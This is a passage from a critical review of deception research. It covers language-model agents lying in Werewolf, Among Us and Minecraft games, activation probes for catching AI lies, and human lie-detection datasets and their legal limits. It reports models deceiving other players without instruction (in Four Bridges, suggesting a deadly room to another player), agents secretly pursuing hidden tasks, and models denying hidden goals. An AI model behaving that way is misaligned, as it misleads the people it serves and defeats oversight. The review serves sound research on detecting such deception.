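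The separate label for lying only partly solves this. The RepEng probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lies, and a probe trained on Among Us itself reached 0.86. Suppose everyone speaks equally often, impostors lie half the time and crewmates never lie. A detector that recognised every impostor but couldn't tell their lies from their true statements would still reach an AUROC of 0.92, because most honest statements come from crewmates. Testing whether a probe detects lying therefore requires comparing true and false statements by the same impostors.

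Probes trained on deliberate dishonesty failed on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with correct and incorrect answers. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest this is because a wrong answer in the text doesn't make the model try to deceive. They let Phi-4 continue from the start of some wrong answers, and in one case it wrote that crossed eyes get "tired and sore" instead of stuck. In another, it didn't correct the false claim that Henry VIII holds a turkey leg in his portrait, and added the painter's name and a date. It would be reassuring if the probes ignored honest mistakes. The explanation is plausible, but this small sample doesn't establish it.

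They also searched for sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns in the activations that often correspond to a recognisable idea. One feature related to promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. But when they tried to use the best features to make impostors more honest, the impostors either behaved as before or produced nonsense.

### WOLF and the speaker's own label

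Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, label deception one statement at a time. Eight copies of a language model, which they do not name, play Werewolf as four Villagers, two Werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor. After each statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, diverted attention or made something up. The other players give their own verdict and a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A listener's overall suspicion then becomes:

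new suspicion = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × previous suspicion

If a listener's suspicion of a player was 0.4 and the latest statement scores 0.9, it rises to 0.75.

The approach resembles that of the Diplomacy study in which people labelled their own lies, and it can capture misleading omissions that MIDA's labels miss. But the models' labels look unreliable. Werewolves called 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76 per cent), and Villagers called 107 of 150 deceptive (71 per cent), although Villagers have little reason to deceive. The models may have counted ordinary caution as deception. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective and that asking for them may change how the models play.

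The paper's totals don't agree. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31 per cent of Werewolves' turns, but the breakdown by role covers only 324 statements. At an average of 32.4 statements per game, 100 games should have produced 3,240.

Agarwal and colleagues report that listeners' accusations were right 71 to 73 per cent of the time, but their overall accuracy was 52 per cent. In the published counts, 1,228 of the 1,711 judgements (72 per cent) concern statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive. Calling every statement deceptive would therefore match the listeners' precision and beat their accuracy. The AUROC of the listeners' suspicion scores was 0.55 to 0.58, so they were barely better than chance at detecting deception.

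The results by type of deception are more surprising:

| Speaker's label | Statements | Average share of listeners who suspected deception |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 426 | 51.4% |
| Omission | 129 | 57.5% |
| Distortion | 76 | 35.5% |
| Misdirection | 51 | 45.5% |
| Fabrication | 28 | 40.1% |

Agarwal and colleagues write that listeners often miss omissions but flag fabrications more reliably. But the table shows the opposite, with listeners suspecting fabrications less often than honest statements, though there were only 28 fabrications.

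Suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52 to 62 per cent over the course of a game, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor stayed around 45 per cent. This would suggest that longer conversations help listeners identify liars. But in another table, average suspicion of the Doctor is 60.8 per cent, the highest of any role, so the trend needs checking against the raw logs.

### Deception through action

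In a text game, a model deceives mainly through what it writes. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) included physical behaviour by building MineAmongUs, a version of Among Us inside the video game Minecraft, with two impostors and six crewmates. The players are vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They can talk only during meetings, when they can't move.

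Two of the researchers went through 48 game logs and identified 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour by impostors. Twelve are verbal, such as inventing an alibi. The other 11 are physical, such as pretending to do a task, killing only when no witness is near, or reporting the body of one's own victim. These physical acts are deliberate moves, so they are more like bluffs than the nervous gestures that researchers look for in people.

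Many of these acts look innocent from outside. An impostor standing at a workstation might be pretending to work or just waiting. Impostors therefore write a private line about the purpose of each action, and Qwen3.6-27B, the model that labels the games, uses these lines as evidence. The two people agreed well with each other (kappa 0.79). Agreement between the model and the people was 0.71, but Ahn and colleagues call this figure kappa in one place and a rank correlation in another, so it is unclear how the two figures compare.

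In the first experiment, the team varied the players' memory, planning and instructions over 192 games. The acts most strongly associated with impostor wins were killing without witnesses (a correlation of 0.43) and fleeing after a kill (0.41). Inventing an alibi had almost no correlation with winning (−0.02). Ahn and colleagues conclude that physical deception contributes more to winning than talk does. But killing crewmates is a way to win, so these correlations may largely reflect the number of kills. To isolate the effect of deception, one could compare impostors with the same number of kills and see whether the stealthier ones won more often.

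Discussion had little chance to decide these games. Crewmates won 105 of them, but only seven by voting out the impostors and the rest by completing their tasks.

In the second experiment, 12 models played 1,152 games. The three most successful impostor models pretended to do a task 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. Pretending to work might help a model win, or better models might do more of everything. In the first experiment, the same behaviour had a slightly negative correlation with winning (−0.07). Models that won often as impostors also tended to win as crewmates, which again suggests that general skill matters a great deal.

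When the models playing impostors had only a first-person view, they made no kills in ten games. The researchers then gave every player a text description of the whole map, including other players' last known positions. Ahn and colleagues say their results describe deception within the game and do not directly measure a general ability to deceive.

### Does a lie in a game show a disposition to deceive?

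A lie told by a model playing an impostor shows that the model can deceive, but is weak evidence that it tends to, because the rules give the impostor a goal that requires deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also distinguish capability from propensity, although they hope the game resembles situations in which deception helps an AI system reach its goals. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which analyses AI-written dialogue from Chinese Werewolf, labels speakers by their assigned roles and warns users not to equate deception in the game with lying in the real world.

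A test can show a disposition to deceive only if the model could reasonably choose honesty. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this with a game that has no deceptive role. Four models choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". One player knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone does. A player alone in a food room gets 2 points, two players who share one get 1 point each, and three or more get nothing. A player who enters the death room loses a point.

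The informed player can warn the others and still get the top score, but it has a reason to keep quiet. If all four players survive and spread out as evenly as possible, two must share a room and the average score is 1.5. If one enters the death room, the other three can each score 2.

Casey and colleagues ran 392 games, 49 with each of eight recent models as the informed player. They classified the informed player's behaviour as deceptive in 73 per cent of games. The rate was 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models mostly suggested the death room to another player, while Grok mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone there. The researchers put only one game in the category for false statements about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge.

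This result is more worrying than a lie by an impostor, because nobody told the models to deceive. Suggesting a room that the speaker knows is deadly is deceptive even without a false statement, since the listener will assume that the speaker knows of no danger. It is less clear that silence is deceptive. Casey and colleagues deliberately count leaving others uninformed as deception, but a player who says nothing may not be trying to make anyone believe something false. Much of Grok's 100 per cent depends on counting silence as deception.

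The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the situation. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when every player was told that someone had the information. The models may have been responding to the risk of exposure, or the announcement may have made sharing the information seem like part of the task. Only one model changed its behaviour when the informed player learned that the death room was permanently fatal. The 73 per cent rate comes from one game with one set of incentives, and the models may have treated that game as a contest for points, so the rate wouldn't necessarily apply to an assistant working for a real user.

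### Do detectors trained on games work elsewhere?

The RepEng probe shows that a detector can transfer from simple examples of dishonesty to a game. Detecting deception outside games would require transfer in the opposite direction. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on Among Us, tested them on their other datasets, and describe them as effective in other settings. But those datasets contain short examples of honest and dishonest text, sometimes with an instruction to pretend, so they are far from an AI agent that misleads its user during a long task. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also trains probes on text by models told to pretend, and claims only to test them in simpler settings.

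Hollinsworth and colleagues provide stronger evidence about realistic tasks. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software, and trained probes to detect statements a model believes to be false. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary computer task and, in some runs, a hidden task the user didn't request. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores when the agent's answer was "Yes" with those when it was "No".

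The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, slightly higher than the 0.977 of the strongest language model that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. In another test, two models denied having a hidden goal in identical words, so a reader could not tell from the transcript which one had been trained to have it. A probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995.

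These results show that probes can transfer across very different kinds of lies, but not that training on lies from games alone is enough, because the probes were trained on all 28 sources together. The agents in SHADE-Arena were also told to pursue the hidden task, so this is another test of assigned deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes also work on models that lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure, which is closer to a model's ordinary behaviour. But their probes target false statements and are not designed to catch misleading true statements or the silence that was common in *Four Bridges*.

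A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use software tools under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive cases. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. With the same rates on 10,000 cases, 100 of them deceptive, the stricter setting would catch about 19 deceptive cases and raise 99 false alarms. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's main results don't include detection rates at such low false-alarm rates, so it is hard to tell how useful their probes would be in practice.

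Methods for making models more honest can also carry over to a game. Casey and colleagues steered Qwen3.6-27B during play along a direction in its activations that other researchers had associated with honesty. Deceptive behaviour fell to zero in 49 games, though this is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. Further training for honesty left deception in 6 per cent of games. These results are more encouraging than the failed attempt in Among Us, but the model, method and game were all different.

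None of the studies discussed here applies MIDA or *MISID* to AI speakers, so using these datasets to detect deception by AI systems remains a proposal. MIDA's labelling rule would be fairly easy to reuse. Kang and colleagues compare each statement with what the player knew, and a game log contains that information for every model. If an impostor says "I was in Electrical", the recorded movements show whether this is true. Such labels would separate an impostor's lies from its honest remarks, which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's deception label doesn't do. They would also avoid WOLF's reliance on a model's report about itself.

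The human recordings could help test whether a judge that recognises people's lies also recognises lies by AI models. Researchers would need AI games with the same roles and night actions, and would have to give the judge only the transcripts of both the human and AI games. *MISID*'s labels for mismatches between words and faces have no direct equivalent in a text game. The closest substitute is a mismatch between what a model says and what it does, such as claiming to have repaired a machine when the log shows that it never entered the room.

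## Whether lessons from games carry over to human deception elsewhere

A model that recognises Anna's lies in Werewolf would be more useful if it also worked on a false insurance claim or a police statement. Research on persuasion doesn't depend on that. Lai and colleagues' labels show how players accuse, defend and question one another, and a text model trained on the YouTube games recognised these strategies in the Ego4D games too. Most of the other uses are only proposals:

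- Content moderation: Kang and colleagues mention moderation platforms and conversational agents as systems that need to recognise deceptive intent, but they test neither.
- Fraud and security: Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SVC 2025*, a report on a lie-detection contest, name security screening and fraud prevention. The datasets they describe come from courtrooms, laboratories and a game show.
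- Police and court work: *Semantics of Subterfuge* (2026) lists checking complaints, identifying false reports and analysing trial transcripts. It also warns that data are scarce and errors costly, and calls human oversight essential.
- Training interviewers: people could practise on recorded games, where the answer is known. Hartwig and Bond's finding that cues are weak suggests that practice at reading faces would help little. Practice at comparing a claim with what the speaker could have known seems more promising, but somebody would have to test it.

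### How a lie in a game differs from other lies

In the game, Anna has permission to lie, and the other players expect her to. She risks only losing the round, and on television she may also want to entertain people. Each of these differences from lying outside games could change how she behaves.

*Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) describes a theory that lies can be detected when the liar's guilt, disgust or fear of being caught shows in the face or voice. A player lying in a game has little reason to feel any of these. If the theory is right, a model trained on players' faces has few signs of these emotions to learn from, or may learn to recognise amusement instead. A model that did learn to recognise fear could mistake innocent defendants for liars in court, because they can be afraid too.

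Researchers disagree about how high the stakes are in a given game. Soldner and colleagues presume that they are high in *Box of Lies* because the players want to win in front of a large audience, while Camara and colleagues classify the same game as low-stakes. Both views are reasonable, since the celebrities who play face no legal penalty for lying but may care a lot about looking clever. Laboratory games often use money to create stakes. *Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection* (2021) describes one in which players won $10 if others believed their truthful answers and $20 if others believed their lies.

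Werewolf players expect lies and question honest claims as well as false ones, so an honest Villager has to defend herself much as a Werewolf does. In ordinary conversation people usually believe each other, and a speaker who suddenly offers a long justification may stand out more.

Motivation has the best evidence of these differences. In the 2003 meta-analysis of cues to deception, some cues were stronger when people had a reason to succeed. None of the studies discussed here changes permission, expectation or audience while keeping everything else the same. A study could do this for permission by having the same people play two versions of a game for the same prize, one with rules that allow lies about a player's role and one with rules that forbid them but leave players able to cheat.

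### What MIDA's cross-test measures

Kang and colleagues tried two older methods on MIDA's Ego4D games, and both did badly. The one developed for Real-Life Trial, a dataset of courtroom videos, had a binary accuracy of 11.8 per cent, and the one from *Box of Lies* had 7.1 per cent.

This is at most a test of transfer into Werewolf, so it can't show whether a model trained on Werewolf would work in a courtroom. Testing that would require training a model on MIDA and running it on conversations outside the game, with reliable labels for what the speakers believed.

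The test may not even measure transfer into the game. The original methods choose between truth and deception, so guessing would get about half of the factual statements right. The adapted methods scored 7 and 12 per cent on these statements, which means they mostly answered NEUTRAL, a label the original methods don't have. If Kang and colleagues added it by retraining the methods on Werewolf dialogue, the test shows that the old features work badly in this game, but it doesn't show whether knowledge of courtroom lies carries over. The paper doesn't explain how the team trained or adapted the methods. It also credits *Box of Lies* to a 2018 paper on a different dataset, so it is unclear what the team ran.

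### Real-Life Trial and its labels

Real-Life Trial, a dataset from 2015, is the usual example of high-stakes lies on video. It has 121 clips, averaging 28 seconds, of 56 defendants and witnesses. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) write in *SVC 2026* that the labels, 61 deceptive and 60 truthful, are based on guilty verdicts, not-guilty verdicts and exonerations. Camara and colleagues say instead that the police verified the testimonies, and they consider the labels objective.

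A guilty verdict is fairly good evidence that "I didn't kill him" was a lie, but much weaker evidence about whatever else the defendant says in the same clip. Courts also make mistakes, and some of the dataset's truthful clips show people whom the Innocence Project helped to clear. If researchers had labelled these people's denials by the original verdicts, they would have marked honest statements as lies. Camara and colleagues cite a finding that 53 per cent of exonerations in the United States between 1989 and 2012 involved deception, so a witness's successful lie can cause a wrong verdict.

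The labels also correlate with the speaker's sex. In the 110 videos that Camara and colleagues kept after removing unsuitable ones, 35.3 per cent of the women's videos were truthful, compared with 78.6 per cent of the men's. A program that called every woman a liar and every man honest would therefore be right on 77 of the 110 videos, or 70 per cent. The dataset's creators reported accuracies of 60 to 75 per cent, according to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023). Some later papers report more than 90 per cent, but a high score on these videos is weak evidence of lie detection unless the researchers have ruled out this shortcut.

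A model can also use a person's identity as a shortcut, as it can in *MISID*. One person appears in 21 of the 110 videos, and most clips of the same defendant probably have the same label because the labels follow the outcome of the case.

Different teams also use different parts of the dataset. *Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction from Videos* (2018) discarded 40 clips because software couldn't locate the facial features or the camera showed something other than the speaker. Other teams kept 108 or 110 clips. One team with 108 clips counted 47 speakers and another counted 58, more than the 56 in the full dataset. This is worrying because researchers need to know which clips show the same person to keep anyone from appearing in both the training and test data.

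### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

Camara and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer out of a game. They trained a video network on *Box of Lies* and tested it on the courtroom videos in Real-Life Trial. To make the labels comparable, they gave each round of the game one label, according to whether the player described the object truthfully. The network was more accurate on the courtroom videos than on the game it was trained on. But when the team added game videos to the courtroom training data, accuracy on the courtroom videos fell.

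The first result is encouraging, and the sex of the speakers doesn't easily explain it. Men lied more often than women in the game videos, so a network that learned this pattern would do badly on the courtroom videos. But the team had only 93 game videos, 34 of them showing the same person, and 110 courtroom videos. With so few videos, chance can move an accuracy near 50 per cent by about 10 points either way. Beating a poor score on the game would also be weak evidence. The result justifies repeating the experiment with more people, but not using game data to judge witnesses.

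Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried many more combinations in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*. They trained models on two laboratory datasets and tested them on Real-Life Trial, using seven kinds of input and model and three ways of mixing the training data. The 21 results range from 43.9 to 69.2 per cent and average 54.8. One speech model, which used the raw sound, scored above 64 per cent all three times, so the voice may contain useful cues. Alternatively, that model may have associated high voices with lying, which would help on Real-Life Trial because most of the women's clips are labelled deceptive.

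In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found similar limits after training a multimodal model on three datasets. In DOLOS, contestants on a British comedy show tell true or invented stories about themselves. In Bag-of-Lies, volunteers describe pictures and choose whether to lie. In MU3D, volunteers describe people they like or dislike, sometimes claiming to feel the opposite. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent.

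| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| DOLOS, game show | 73.2 | 63.5 |
| Bag-of-Lies, laboratory | 63.5 | 59.6 |
| MU3D, laboratory | 61.3 | 57.2 |

The last two rows include transfer from a game show, because the training data included DOLOS. The model did only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The 59.6 per cent result doesn't correspond to a whole number of Bag-of-Lies's 325 clips, but it would fit 62 out of 104. If the test was that small, the 95 per cent interval is about 9 points either way and extends almost to chance.

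Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, without training it on any of these datasets, and it scored 66.4 per cent on DOLOS. Their own model scored lower on DOLOS after training on the two laboratory datasets, so it is doubtful that training a model on one kind of lie helps it much with another.

A model's accuracy at detecting deception can fall even between national versions of the same game show. Huang and colleagues collected 1,695 clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, in which three people claim the same identity and two of them are lying. Average accuracy was 62.6 per cent when the model was trained and tested on the same country, and 57.7 per cent across countries. Two-thirds of the clips are deceptive, so always answering "deceptive" would be right 66.7 per cent of the time if the tests kept that proportion. None of the 16 published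 accuracies reaches this, although Huang and colleagues describe the results as strong generalisation.

The best team in the 2025 contest scored 62.4 per cent and the best in 2026 scored 71.4 per cent, but the two scores may not be comparable because neither report names the dataset used for the final ranking. The 2026 winners converted measurements of facial movement into phrases such as "clearly active" and had a language model interpret them.

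The runner-up in 2026 had an accuracy of 57.6 per cent but an F1 of only 7.7. These figures imply that correct answers for the class measured by F1 made up just 1.8 per cent of the clips, and correct answers for the other class about 56 per cent. A program that always chose the other class would therefore have had an accuracy of at least about 56 per cent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that differences between datasets remain difficult to handle, which seems right even with the winner's improvement.

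Apart from Real-Life Trial, the named datasets all contain lies told for entertainment or for an experiment. If a model trained on a comedy show could also detect lies in a laboratory, that wouldn't establish that it can recognise an insurance fraudster.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a detector is right about 80 per cent of lies and 80 per cent of truthful statements, which is better than any of the cross-dataset results above. If 5 per cent of statements are lies, 1,000 statements contain 50 lies and 950 truths:

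- The detector flags 40 of the 50 lies.
- It also flags 190 of the 950 truthful statements.
- Of its 230 alarms, 40 are correct, or about 17 per cent.

In general, if p is the share of lies, s the share of lies that the detector flags and f the share of truths that it flags by mistake, the share of alarms that are correct is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If half the statements were lies, 80 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Many test datasets are close to that balance, so a detector can look far more useful in tests than it would be in practice. If 5 per cent of statements were lies, the detector would have to classify nearly 96 per cent of truthful statements correctly, while still catching 80 per cent of the lies, for half its alarms to be correct.

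False alarms are more likely in long interviews. If an honest person makes 20 statements and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. Real errors aren't independent, because a detector that misreads someone's nervous manner may do so throughout the interview. Some honest people would then be flagged repeatedly and others not at all.

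A detector could still help to choose which documents to check first, when checking takes little effort and harms nobody. In the example, 5 per cent of all statements are lies, compared with 1.3 per cent of those the detector doesn't flag. Treating a flag as evidence against a person is much harder to defend. Kang and colleagues caution against using models trained on MIDA in high-stakes settings such as forensic interrogation or hiring.

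### iBorderCtrl and European law

The iBorderCtrl project, which ran from 2016 to 2019 with EU research funding, piloted lie detection for border checks with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions in front of a webcam, and software analysed their small facial movements for signs of deception. The result contributed to a risk score for human border guards.

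Published accounts of an early test with about 30 volunteers, some of them told to lie, put the accuracy at around 75 per cent. The volunteers who lied had no journey at risk, so their lies were more like Anna's than a smuggler's. Even if the accuracy carried over perfectly, most alarms would be false if serious lies were rare. If 100 of 100,000 travellers lied about something serious, the system would flag 75 of them along with 24,975 honest travellers, so only about 0.3 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

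The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies polygraphs and similar AI tools as high-risk, rather than banning them outright, where other law permits police, migration, asylum or border authorities to use them. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For these uses, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

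Employers face a stricter rule. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover a tool that infers fear from an employee's face and treats it as a sign of lying. It is less clear whether it covers a tool that outputs only "deceptive", because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, but the ban itself mentions only emotions. A program that analyses only the wording of a job applicant's answers would probably fall outside the ban, though AI systems that evaluate applicants are also high-risk under the Act.
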